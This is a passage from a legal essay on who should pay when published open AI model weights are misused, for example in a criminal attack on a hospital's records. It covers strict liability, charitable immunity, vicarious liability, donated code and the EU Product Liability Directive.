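These laws do not by themselves explain why it is fair to make someone pay for creating a danger. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, George Fletcher (1972) argues that victims have a right to compensation for harm from a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risk they imposed on the defendant. So people who expose each other to roughly equal risks owe each other nothing unless someone is at fault. Fletcher tests this on two old cases.

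In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s, water from a new reservoir broke through into a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay, although only his independent contractors were at fault. The legal scholar George Fletcher explains that a reservoir was an unusual danger among coal mines. In textile country, full of mills and dams, every owner would have exposed the others to flooding. Strict liability there would have replaced the risk of being flooded with the risk of having to pay for a flood.

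The other case, *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), concerned a captain who kept his ship tied to a dock in Minnesota during a two-day storm. Leaving would have been foolhardy, but the ship did $500 of damage to the dock, and the shipowner had to pay. The court reasoned that he had in effect used someone else's property to save his own. Fletcher instead argues that the ship endangered the dock far more than the dock endangered the ship. Gain explains this case at least as well as risk does, but it explains much less well why someone flying home from a holiday should pay for damage to a roof they crash into.

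Fletcher holds that the social value of an activity does not affect the victim's right. A negligence court may excuse a risk because it is useful, but Fletcher objects that this makes one person bear a loss for everyone else's benefit. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) traces his own principle to Kant and the weighing of costs and benefits to utilitarianism.

On this view, the hospital has a strong claim because treating patients and keeping their records did not expose C to a comparable danger. C's motives and wealth do not affect that claim, and neither do the model's benefits to clinics. C may still have an excuse, because Fletcher separates the victim's right to recover from whether this defendant should have to pay. Someone who could not have known of a danger hidden in their conduct may escape liability. C might argue that nobody knew the model could break into networks,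 but this would be less persuasive if C had skipped the relevant tests or had good reason to expect that such a capable model would have undiscovered abilities.

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Adam Slavny rejects Fletcher's principle. He finds no compelling moral reason for it and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefited from the activity. If a pilot crashes while flying medicine to a village at the villagers' request, it seems too simple to say that the pilot owes them compensation just because they posed no danger to the plane.

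Slavny's considerations do not clearly favour C. The hospital could have updated its software, but C could have avoided the entire risk by keeping the file private. The benefits are harder to assess. A hospital that used the free model every day would have a weaker claim than one that had never heard of the model. On this approach, gain matters again, but as one consideration among several, and the victim's gain can matter as much as the defendant's.

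### Six factors for abnormal danger

The main objection to the risk-creation theory is that everyone creates risks. The hospital created one when it connected its records to a network, and so did the teacher who taught the criminal to program. If creating a risk were enough for liability, a victim could sue almost anyone. Legal systems therefore add limits. French courts, for example, generally impose liability for harm caused by a motionless thing only if it was defective or in an abnormal position. In 2012 the Cour de cassation rejected a claim by a man who had tripped over a low white wall outside a shop. The wall was in good condition and easy to see.

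American law has the most detailed test for which dangers justify strict liability. It appears in section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes and tries to improve the law. Courts often follow the Restatement but do not have to. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The judge weighs them together, and no single factor is essential. Under the official commentary, strict liability applies equally to people who gain nothing financially from the activity.

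The first factor is a high degree of risk. If a hundred thousand people download a capable model, each may be very unlikely to commit a crime with it, but at least one almost certainly will. A court has to decide whether to measure the risk from each download or from all of them together. Considering them together makes sense because C made one decision to publish and the file remained available to everyone. But the court would have to compare that combined risk with what criminals could already do without the file.

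The judge must also consider how great the harm is likely to be. Most misuse of a model might be spam and fake reviews, which cause many small losses. An attack that shuts down hospital records is much more serious, and a court should give this factor more weight if the model makes such attacks practical. A small model that only translates recipes would score low on both this factor and the degree of risk.

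The factor that most favours the hospital is the inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care. Once the file is public, C can do almost nothing to make it safer. The test is whether C could have published the weights safely. The option of not publishing doesn't count, since a contractor could also eliminate the risk of blasting by never blasting. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability when a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car, because reasonable care could have prevented the leak. If developers learn to remove dangerous abilities reliably before publication, releasers will have a similar argument, and negligence will become a better fit than strict liability.

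Courts also look at whether the activity is in common usage. Driving is dangerous, but almost everyone does it, whereas few people blast rock. Many people download and adapt models, but far fewer train and publish powerful ones. C's activity would be common if a judge described it as "using open models", but not if the judge described it as "publishing a model that can attack computer networks". The narrower description is more accurate because C's upload exposed the hospital to danger.

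The fifth factor is whether the activity is inappropriate to the place. A contractor who blasts in a desert endangers fewer people than one who blasts in a city. Weights have no comparable location, because a file uploaded in Zurich is available in Lima a moment later. A court could ignore the factor or consider the audience instead, asking whether C might have given the file to twenty vetted researchers rather than the whole internet. This reading would serve the factor's purpose, but it goes far beyond the ordinary meaning of "place".

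The final factor is the extent to which the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community. According to the commentary, a community may come to treat a dangerous industry as normal if the community's prosperity depends on it. The judge could count the external benefits of releasing weights. This factor would therefore favour B in the earlier example, where the help to users was worth twice the damage.

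The value in question is social value, not the defendant's profit. A, the company, cannot escape liability by showing that the release was lucrative, and earning nothing does not make C liable. All three releasers published the same file, so its value to users is the same in each case. A's revenue may be evidence of that value, because customers usually pay for things that help them. For B and C, the court needs other evidence, such as testimony from clinics that rely on the model.

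Considering an activity's usefulness makes the test less like a pure risk-creation theory, because it can limit liability for reasons other than the size of the risk. Fletcher observed that under the first Restatement of the 1930s, courts seemed to consider only the danger of an "ultrahazardous" activity. The second Restatement added usefulness. A very valuable release may therefore escape strict liability even when it is very dangerous, and the hospital then has to prove negligence.

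### A narrower test

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) replaces the six factors with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's location and its value to the community are no longer among the criteria.

Under this test, physical harm means injury to people or damage to tangible property, so C could argue that a week without records may not qualify, although a patient's death because doctors couldn't see an allergy warning would. If the danger was hidden, C could also argue that it wasn't foreseeable, which is much the same excuse that Fletcher allows. The test also requires a danger that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. C would point out that the criminal took none, so this danger may not meet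 that requirement.

Common usage matters more in this test than in the earlier one because the victim's claim under it fails if the activity is common. The commentary connects the requirement with reciprocity, since when many people carry on an activity, they impose its risks on one another. It also treats some activities as common even if only one company engages in them. For example, few companies transmit electricity, but wires reach almost every home, so transmission is in common usage.

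Releasers could use the example of electricity to argue that publishing weights is common if most people use products built on free models, even though few people publish weights. Awkwardly, this defence would grow stronger as more people used free models, although there may also be more copies for criminals to use. The comparison with electricity is also incomplete, because a household with an electricity supply gets light and heat in return for the danger from the wires, while a hospital that has never used C's model gets nothing comparable. A better test would compare the particular ability that caused the harm with what people commonly publish. Releasing a translation model may be ordinary by now, but that doesn't make it ordinary to release a model that can shut down a hospital.

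### Which act creates the risk?

A court that finds released weights dangerous enough still has to identify who created the danger. One company may train a model, another organization may publish it, a website may host it, and a student may fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it can do. In *Indiana Harbor*, Judge Richard Posner held that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances. The hospital therefore has to identify which activity created the risk, rather than just say that the file is dangerous.

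| Act | Contribution to the danger | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Gives the model its abilities | Nearly complete while the weights stay private |
| Publishing | Lets strangers run and alter the model | None over downloaded copies |
| Hosting | Makes the file easy to find and download | Can remove its own copy |
| Fine-tuning | May add abilities or remove safeguards | Complete until the new version is public |

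Training is a poor place to fix liability for misuse of published weights, even though the misuse couldn't happen without it. A company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it on a secure server exposes outsiders mainly to the risk of theft. This is a little like the reservoir in *Rylands*, which was dangerous because the water might escape. If the company later publishes the weights, it releases them deliberately. For the hospital, that decision matters more than the decision to train the model.

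Publishing is usually the best candidate for the act that creates the danger, because it exposes the public and the publisher cannot undo it. The person who trained the model may still be liable. If C publishes weights stolen from A, a rule aimed at publication makes C liable, and the hospital would have to base any claim against A on something else, such as poor security.

Hosting sites usually add less to the danger. If ten sites carry the same file, removing it from one makes little difference to a determined criminal, though a site that is the only source may matter almost as much as the publisher. Unlike C, a hosting site has made no individual decision about the file, at least until someone warns it. A court applying a theory based only on the creation of risk would have to decide whether automatic hosting is enough for liability, or whether the site must know what it is distributing.

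Fine-tuning can turn a harmless release into a dangerous one. Suppose B's model succeeds in one in ten test attacks on a hospital network. C fine-tunes it on examples of software flaws and publishes a version that succeeds in four in ten, which the criminal uses. B supplied most of the model's general abilities, but C quadrupled its success rate at the task that caused the harm. It would be unfair to treat B as the publisher of C's version or C as the creator of the whole model.

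Faleiros Júnior and Oliveira suggest handling several contributors under article 942 of Brazil's Civil Code, which lets the victim hold those who contributed to the harm jointly liable and recover the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares from them. On the test results alone, B's share would be a quarter and C's three quarters. The hospital would not have to wait for them to agree on the shares, but if C has no money, B would end up paying for both.

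## How the law has treated harm done without profit

In much of the United States, a charity such as B could once have answered the hospital's claim by saying that charities do not pay damages. American courts adopted this immunity in the 1870s and abandoned most of it during the twentieth century. The profit theory can be tested against this history and against older disputes about employers, reservoirs, animals and gifts, because in each, judges or legislators had to decide whether a defendant's lack of profit mattered.

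### The rise and fall of charitable immunity

American courts took charitable immunity from English law after English judges had given it up. In 1846 Lord Cottenham remarked that paying damages out of a trust fund would divert the money from the donor's purpose. The claimant in that case complained that a charity had wrongly excluded him from its benefits, not that it had injured him. English courts had rejected the idea by 1871, but Massachusetts adopted it in 1876, in a case where a charity patient complained that a hospital had set his broken thigh badly. Maryland followed in 1885. Justice Wiley Rutledge traced this history in *President & Directors of Georgetown College v. Hughes* (D.C. Cir. 1942) and thought that neither state's court had known English law had changed.

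The English judges had thought trustees who did wrong should pay the victim out of their own pockets. But the directors of an incorporated charity are not personally liable for an employee's carelessness. If the charity was immune as well, the victim could sue only the employee, who might have no money.

By 1930 almost every American jurisdiction exempted charities from at least some claims, according to *Charities—Liability in Tort—Effect of Liability Insurance*, a law review note on a case against Boston University. The claimant had fallen on ice outside a university building. The court held that the university was exempt even though it had insurance for such accidents. One of the usual reasons for the exemption was to keep charitable funds from going to injured claimants, but here an insurer would have paid.

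In *Hughes v. President of Georgetown College* (1940), Susan Hughes was a nurse whom a paying patient had hired at the college's hospital. As she walked along a corridor, a student nurse rushed out of a ward and pushed a swing door into her back, throwing her to the floor and permanently disabling her. A jury found that the student nurse had been careless. The trial judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, noted that the college was a charity insured for up to $25,000. He allowed Hughes to recover because she was a stranger to the charity, not one of the people it existed to help.

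All six appeal judges agreed that the college had to pay, but three accepted the trial judge's narrow ground, while Rutledge and two others rejected the immunity altogether. Rutledge argued that charity concerns a person's motive and not their duty. He wrote that charity may be kind but "in the common law it cannot be careless", so someone who helps for nothing must still take care.

Rutledge also found it odd that a doctor who treated a poor patient without charge was liable for a careless mistake, while the hospital where it happened was immune. He thought that if the law had to exempt one of them, it should be the individual, because institutions survive misfortunes that would ruin a person.

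The old immunity would have had the same odd effect on free releases. B, the institute, would have escaped liability, while C, the doctoral student, would have had to pay in full despite having far less money. The immunity would also have divided the victims, because many courts let strangers sue a charity but barred its beneficiaries from doing so. A hospital that used B's model every day might have lost its claim, while one that had never heard of the model could have recovered damages.

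Only half the court had endorsed Rutledge's reasoning, so the question stayed open in the District of Columbia. In *Heimbuch v. President and Directors of Georgetown College* (1966), a judge of the U.S. District Court there again had to decide whether Georgetown was immune. At the time of the injury, the college was paying about $30,000 to $40,000 a year for liability insurance. Courts and legislatures in most states have since abolished or limited the immunity.

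The college had to pay for the student nurse's carelessness without anyone showing that the college itself had done anything wrong. Lawyers have often justified this rule by the employer's profit. So a defender of the profit theory, which is about liability without fault, can't set the case aside just because the nurse was at fault.

### Employers that seek no profit

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it took every care in choosing and supervising them. The usual justification is that a business that profits from its employees' work should also bear the losses it causes. Employers that make no profit are a test of this justification.

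The Children's Foundation, a non-profit organization in British Columbia, ran two homes for emotionally troubled children. Its staff did everything a parent would do, including bathing the children and tucking them in at night. The foundation hired a man named Curry after checking his background and being told he was suitable. He was a paedophile, and he abused several children, including Patrick Bazley. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held the foundation vicariously liable for the abuse.

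Justice Beverley McLachlin of the Supreme Court of Canada asked whether the employer had significantly increased the risk of the wrong by giving the employee the job. Providing the time and place for the wrong is not enough, so an employer is not liable when a security guard commits arson for his own amusement. The foundation was liable because it had given Curry private, parental authority over vulnerable children. McLachlin mentioned profit only in brackets, as something an enterprise earns "in many cases", when she explained why the court would make an enterprise bear its full costs.

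The foundation asked for an exemption for non-profit bodies, arguing that liability without fault was unfair to an organization doing work the public needed. McLachlin sympathized but replied that, from the child's point of view, the foundation had increased the danger, however good its work. She also rejected the claim that charities cannot supervise volunteers as closely as companies supervise their staff. A charity still has to screen and supervise the people it relies on.

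The foundation's remaining argument was that liability might close a charity down. A charity often cannot raise its prices to cover damages, as a company can, and it may struggle to find insurance against claims of sexual abuse. This turns the capacity argument for the profit theory into a defence. McLachlin rejected the defence without claiming that charities could find the money. She objected that it would leave abused children uncompensated for the sake of services that benefit other people, which in her view smacked of "crass and unsubstantiated utilitarianism". When neither side is at fault, she thought it fairer to put the loss on the one that introduced the risk and could better control it.

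The first half of that answer applies equally to B and the clinics that use its model. The point about control is weaker for B, because the foundation could supervise its homes every day, while B could control the risk only before it published the file.

McLachlin left it to the legislature to protect charities if they needed it. Legislators can do this without denying victims compensation, as the US Congress did when it agreed to indemnify universities that run nuclear reactors.

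The same judges split four to three on the same day in the Supreme Court of Canada's *G.T.-J. et al. v. Griffiths et al* (1999), usually called *Jacobi v Griffiths*. A non-profit boys' and girls' club offered recreation to local children and expected its programme director, Griffiths, to build a rapport with them. He sexually assaulted two of them, aged 13 and 11. All but one of the assaults took place away from the club and outside working hours. The majority held that the club was not vicariously liable, because it had given Griffiths only a slight opportunity to abuse whatever power he had. They sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether the club itself had been at fault.

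Since both organizations were non-profit, profit cannot explain why one was liable and the other was not. The difference lay in how much each job had increased the danger to children. *Vicarious Liability*, which compares the judgments, suggests that the judges also asked different questions. McLachlin looked for a link between the wrong and the risk the employer had created. Justice Ian Binnie, who wrote for the majority in *Jacobi*, revived an older approach that asks whether the employee was still, in some sense, doing his job. That approach can apply to a charity's employee as much as to a bank's.

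Binnie agreed that non-profit defendants had no exemption, but thought their status deserved some weight because liability without fault may do less to compensate victims or deter wrongdoing when the defendant is not commercial. The capacity argument can therefore make a court slower to extend liability to a charity in a doubtful case, but it does not release a charity that has clearly increased the danger.

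In *Church leader says court rulings could jeopardize church work*, the Anglican Church of Canada warned that the rulings might affect charities' ability to provide residential care and other social services. This was a prediction made when the judgments were new, not evidence that any home had closed.

In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), the UK Supreme Court looked more closely at what counts as a benefit. In 2007 a prisoner at Swansea prison, who was paid £11.55 a week to carry supplies to the kitchen stores, lost his balance and dropped a sack on the back of the catering manager, Mrs Cox. The ministry argued that the prison service was not like an employer because it gave prisoners work to rehabilitate them, acted in the public interest, and did not seek a profit.

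Lord Reed, writing for a unanimous court, held the ministry liable. He said the benefit a defendant gets from someone's work need not "take the form of a profit". It was enough that the prison service was pursuing its own aims, that Inder's work was integral to its operation, and that the service had created a risk that he would work carelessly when it gave him the job. If prisoners had not worked in the kitchen, the prison would have had to pay staff or contractors to do the work.

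The ministry also objected that damages would come out of scarce public funds. Lord Reed was not persuaded, because he thought it would be more unjust if Mrs Cox's compensation depended on whether a prisoner or a civilian had dropped the sack. He also doubted in general that ability to pay justifies liability. He wrote that wealth alone is no reason to make someone pay, and that employers' insurance is a result of their liability, not a reason for it. He left open whether a lack of insurance might matter in some unusual case.

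*Cox* comes close to what Cappelletti calls the wide version of the profit theory, which counts any benefit. The Court of Appeal had reasoned, in almost the words of the Latin maxim, that since the prison service took the benefit of the work, it should also take the burden. Nearly every organization would meet this test, because organizations seldom assign work that serves none of their aims. But the requirement still has some meaning, because Lord Reed distinguished prisoners working in the kitchen from prisoners attending classes, who may further one of the prison's aims but are not working as part of its operation.

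Under these cases, if an engineer at B carelessly skips a test and the hospital suffers as a result, B cannot rely on its charitable status to avoid liability for the engineer. But the cases do not make B vicariously liable for the criminal, because Lord Reed required the defendant to have assigned the wrongdoer's activities, and B assigned the criminal nothing.

### Reservoirs and gas mains

The profit theory has better support in the wording of *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. In 1866 Justice Blackburn said that a person who "for his own purposes" brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it there at his peril. The reservoir supplied a mill, so its owner had a commercial purpose. Supporters of the profit theory can read the phrase as limiting strict liability to people who store dangerous things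 for their own gain.

The phrase came up again in *Dunne v North Western Gas Board* (1964). Water leaking from a main in Liverpool damaged a gas main, and the escaping gas exploded and injured several people, who could not show that anyone had been careless. The Court of Appeal rejected their claims against the nationalized gas board and against the city, which ran the water supply. The court relied largely on the statutes under which the defendants supplied gas and water. But Lord Justice Sellers also doubted whether the board had collected gas for its own purposes, given its duty to supply the public.

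*Dunne* is weaker evidence for the profit theory than it first appears. The board charged its customers, and it differed from the mill owner mainly because Parliament required it to supply gas. Nobody required B or C to publish a model. B was pursuing its charitable mission and C was acting on a belief about open research, and in ordinary English those are their own purposes. The decision would be more useful to a public laboratory that was required by statute to publish its weights.

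In 1913 the Privy Council, in *Rickards v Lothian*, excluded from the *Rylands* rule on dangerous uses of land those that are "proper for the general benefit of the community". Read broadly, this exception could protect B, whose model helps clinics and researchers, and equally A, the company, which released the same file. In 1993 Lord Goff discouraged such a broad reading in a case about solvents from a tannery. He refused to treat storing the solvents as an ordinary use of land just because the business created jobs.

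*Transco v Stockport*, which the House of Lords decided in 2003, is a cleaner test because the defendant was a local council that did not run its flats for profit. A pipe supplying water to a block of the flats leaked, and an embankment collapsed, leaving a gas main exposed. The council escaped strict liability because piping water to flats was an ordinary use of land that created no exceptional danger. A commercial landlord could have relied on the same reason.

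### Pets, farm animals and a riding club

German law is less strict with some people who gain from keeping an animal than with people who keep one without gain. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, the keeper of an animal must pay for the harm it does, whether or not the keeper was careless. But if a domestic animal serves its keeper's occupation, business or subsistence, the keeper can escape liability by proving that they supervised it with reasonable care, or that the harm would have happened even with such care.

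Suppose a dog runs into the road and knocks down a cyclist. If it is a family pet, the family pays even if they had shut the gate and a visitor left it open. If it is a farmer's herding dog, the farmer can avoid paying by proving that they took reasonable care. The narrow version of the profit theory would produce the opposite result, because only the farmer keeps the dog to earn money.

When the code came into force in 1900, it made keepers of all animals strictly liable. Parliament added the exception in 1908, mainly to relieve farmers and small businesses that could not work without animals. The legislators thought that people who depended on animals for a living deserved a lighter rule, though they did not deny that farmers gained from their animals.

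Germany's Federal Court of Justice has applied the section to a non-profit riding club. The club kept horses for its members to ride rather than to earn a living, so it could not use the exception and fell under the stricter rule. A commercial riding school with the same horses could have tried to prove that it had supervised them carefully.

The wide version of the profit theory, which counts pleasure as a gain, can explain part of this. The family enjoys its dog and the club's members enjoy riding, so both should be liable. But the farmer benefits too, and the theory gives no reason to treat the farmer more leniently. The risk-creation theory can't explain the difference either, since a horse is just as dangerous when its owner runs a business. Section 833 is strong evidence that the law can impose strict liability without economic gain, but it gives little support to the view that danger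 alone decides who is liable. German law also doesn't always favour people who earn a living from a danger. It holds laboratories strictly liable for harm from genetically modified organisms, whether their purpose is commercial or academic.

If a legislature copied section 833 for model weights, A could escape liability by proving that it had tested the model carefully, while B and C would have to pay even if they had run the same tests. Few people would defend that result, because A exposed the hospital to the same danger as B and C did, and its business does not depend on publishing weights the way a small farm in 1908 depended on horses.

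### Donated food, blood and code

The hospital in the three cases never accepted anything from a releaser, but other victims will have used the free model themselves, and many people feel that someone who accepts a gift should not complain about its quality. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, answers this objection by comparing free software to donated food and donated blood.

He is writing about open-source code, which anyone may use and change, and which volunteers often maintain. One audit he cites examined 1,067 collections of software and found open-source code in 96 per cent of them and high-risk security flaws in 74 per cent. About 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer.

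One of those maintainers was Lasse Collin, who looked after XZ Utils, a data-compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 a stranger using the name JiaT75 began to contribute. Collin then came under pressure from other accounts to hand over control, and by early 2023 JiaT75 could change the code directly. A year later JiaT75 added a hidden way to break into computers that used the tool. Another unpaid hobbyist, Andres Freund, noticed it before it reached most users.

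The profit theory gives no grounds for holding Collin liable, since Collin earned nothing. According to Choi, most writers on software liability wouldn't hold Collin liable either. They would place the burden on companies that build free code into commercial products. Choi thinks this is a mistake, because the people who maintain a component often know best how it works and how it fails. He argues that without any penalty, they have little reason to change their habits.

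Choi finds that, at common law, giving something away for charity traditionally made no difference to the donor's liability. Legislatures later created safe harbours, which shield donors from liability if they meet certain conditions. In the US, the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996 protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm on purpose. Gross negligence means a serious departure from reasonable care, such as donating meat that the donor knows has been left in the sun for a day.

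Blood is different, because a careful supplier could not always detect an infection. Almost every American state has a statute that treats supplying blood as a service rather than the sale of a product, so patients who receive infected blood can usually sue for negligence but not under strict product liability. These statutes generally protect hospitals that charge for blood as well as those that give it away. Legislators wanted to keep blood available to patients, a reason that applies whether or not the supplier makes a profit.

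The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, another American safe harbour, limits the liability of individuals who volunteer for non-profit bodies but does not protect the bodies themselves. This is close to the order of priority Rutledge suggested in 1942. The Act might protect someone who worked unpaid on B's model, but it would not protect B. It would probably not protect C either, because C acted alone rather than as a volunteer for an organization.

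Choi draws three proposals from this history. First, people who give away code should be liable for fault, but courts should require more than ordinary negligence when charitable interests are at stake. He suggests either gross negligence or a professional standard, which would compare contributors with competent practitioners. Second, platforms that host code, such as GitHub, should have duties of their own, so that investigators can trace who contributed what. Third, the law should exempt code published mainly to express ideas, as in academic research, where the code's function matters less. Choi writes that his analysis extends in principle to open-weight AI models.

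The obvious objection to liability is that volunteers will stop contributing. They earn little or no money from their work and could have kept it to themselves. Most have no company to shield them, no liability insurance and too little money to compensate a victim. Their licences already warn that the code comes "as is". If the first lawsuit bankrupts a hobbyist like Collin, others may decide that releasing a useful tool isn't worth the risk.

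Choi's main reply is that lawmakers faced the same problem with food and blood, where donations were also urgently needed, and still kept some liability for fault. The higher threshold he proposes is also a concession to the objection, because an honest hobbyist who makes an ordinary mistake would not have to pay. This is a reasonable compromise for code, but the history of food and blood donation doesn't show how many programmers would stop. Unlike a supermarket that donates food, Collin had no lawyers or insurance and saved no disposal costs.

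The objection is weaker for the most capable models, because the organizations that can afford to produce them can also pay for lawyers and thorough tests. It is stronger for people like C who fine-tune an existing model at home and publish the result. A rule that deterred them would prevent many small improvements, though it might also keep some dangerous versions offline.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, applies the argument to AI models. He argues that the altruism and social value of a release do not outweigh the usual reasons for requiring care. Many people assume that the label "open source" brings immunity from liability, an assumption Choi traces to the discredited theory of charitable immunity. Their critics have therefore concentrated on whether a particular model deserves the label, which Choi thinks is the wrong dispute.

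This position conflicts somewhat with the higher threshold in *Tainted Source Code*. If courts use gross negligence for gifts and ordinary negligence for products, giving a model away still reduces the releaser's liability. A might claim the easier standard because it charged nothing for the file, even though it hoped to sell cloud services. A professional standard avoids much of this difficulty because a court could ask what a competent developer would have tested, regardless of who employed the developer or why.

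The comparison with tainted food also fits some victims much better than others. It fits a patient who receives a dangerous dose on a free model's advice, but not the hospital, which never chose to use the model. If B was at fault, it was for making the model available to everyone, which is more like leaving a loaded gun in a public park than donating tainted food.

Even where the comparison fits, Choi defends a duty of care, not strict liability. A food donor who stores everything properly owes nothing to a guest who falls ill from contamination nobody could have detected. Similarly, if B ran every test that a competent developer would have run and reasonably decided to publish, B would owe the hospital nothing under Choi's rule.

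## When a free release counts as commercial

Choi would make everyone who gives a model away liable for negligence. Product liability law is stricter, but it applies only to those who release a model commercially. In the European Union, and possibly in the United States, a company that publishes weights as part of its business may have to pay for harm from a defect even if nobody proves negligence. Someone harmed by a volunteer's release of the same file has to sue on other grounds, usually negligence.

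### The European rule

The EU's Product Liability Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It does not cover free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial ...".

The Directive doesn't define software, so a court would first have to decide whether a file of weights is software. Recital 13, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the binding articles, treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. But the recital, which the legislation service Lexaris reproduces, also excludes mere information, such as the text of an e-book or a program's source code. A releaser could argue that weights are mere information because they are only a long list of numbers. The argument is weak, because people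 download weights not to read them but to run them on a computer, where they determine what the system does.

The Directive also covers products that businesses give away as part of their commercial activity, so Company A, which hopes to sell cloud services, is not exempt just because it charged nothing.

*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the German government's bill to implement the Directive, comes with a memorandum that uses recitals 14 and 15 to explain what counts as commercial. Supply by a non-profit organization is generally not commercial. Supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in return for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

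The rule on personal data could bring B, the charitable institute, under the Directive. Suppose B asks everyone who downloads the model for an email address. If B uses the addresses only to send warnings about security flaws, its release stays outside the Directive. If B also uses them to ask for donations, it has used the data for another purpose. On the memorandum's wording, the release then becomes commercial even if nobody donates, although asking for donations does not make the model any more dangerous.

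The memorandum does not discuss a company that takes neither money nor data for a model but hopes that people who like it will buy something else. A's release still looks commercial, because A published the model to win customers. C, the doctoral student, took nothing from anyone and has no business to promote.

Many free releases may not be open-source in the Directive's sense, but their manufacturers can still escape liability. According to the German memorandum, open-source software is software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and pass on. Releases often leave out the code, and some licences restrict use. Under the Directive, however, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the definitions of both require a commercial activity. C could therefore escape liability even after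 publishing only the weights under a restrictive licence, but it would have to prove that the release was not commercial.

### Who can claim

The hospital could not use these rules against any of the three releasers. The Directive gives claims only to natural persons, and it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, such as a hospital's records. But a patient could claim. Suppose that during the week without records, a doctor gives a woman a drug she is allergic to because nobody can see the warning in her file, and the reaction permanently damages her health.

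This patient would be in a stronger position against A than Nobel and colleagues' account of the releaser's defences suggests. An "as is" licence does not affect an injured person's rights under the Directive. A third party's contribution to the harm, here the criminal's, does not reduce A's liability. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order A to disclose relevant evidence, and if A refuses, the court must presume that the model was defective unless A proves otherwise.

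She would still need to show a defect, meaning that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A model that helps a criminal on request may be working as its makers designed it to. Her case would be easier if A had advertised safeguards that failed at the first attempt, and harder if the criminal had spent weeks removing them.

A may also remain responsible for longer than it expects. Under the Directive, a manufacturer controls a product for as long as it can supply updates, and it can be liable for failing to supply those needed for safety. A can always publish a corrected file, so it arguably keeps legal control even after losing all practical control over downloaded copies. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market.

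B and C face none of this, but the Directive preserves national liability on grounds other than a defect. The patient and the hospital could therefore both sue them for negligence, or argue that the release was a dangerous activity under Italy's article 2050. These claims depend on each country's general law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

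### National laws before the December deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. If A published its model in November 2026, someone the model injures in 2028 cannot rely on the new rules unless somebody has since turned the model into a new product.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey the law firm published less than four months before the deadline, found that three of the 27 member states had finished writing the directive into national law. Hungary's parliament adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania's in June 2026 and Croatia's in July. Twelve states had prepared drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

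Germany has since adopted its law implementing the Directive, bringing the total to at least four states. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that it passed the law, which takes effect on 9 December and keeps the exception for non-commercial open-source software. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait, because the Directive does not apply directly.

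The German bill defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business activity. It repeats the exception for software that becomes a component of something else. States have little freedom to word the exception differently, since the Directive forbids both stricter and more lenient rules unless it provides otherwise. An overview by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists several differences between national drafts, but none concerns the open-source exception.

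One of those differences could matter to A. Under the Directive's standard rules, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Covington reports that Germany, Sweden and seven other states have kept this defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. If A's model had a dangerous flaw that no existing test could have revealed, A might have to compensate a patient in Helsinki but not one in Hamburg.

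### Businesses that build on a free model

Some people harmed by a volunteer's model can still bring a strict liability claim despite the exception. Under the German memorandum, a business that builds free software into a product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. For example, if a company uses B's model in an app that helps nurses calculate doses, and the model outputs a made-up dose that injures a patient, the company, not B, must compensate the patient.

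Both theories of liability support this result. The company earns money from the app, and it exposed patients to the model by choosing to use it for doses. It could also have tested the model for that use, which B had no reason to do.

If the company had used A's model instead, the patient could recover the whole sum from either business. The Directive lets a small software maker get the company that builds in its component to waive any right to reclaim the money from it. Covington notes that the German and Slovak drafts leave this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because businesses can already agree to such terms by contract.

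Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. If C removes the safeguards from A's model and republishes it without any commercial purpose, C is outside the rules. A can try to show that the defect arose only after A had published the file. If A succeeds, nobody is strictly liable for the altered version.

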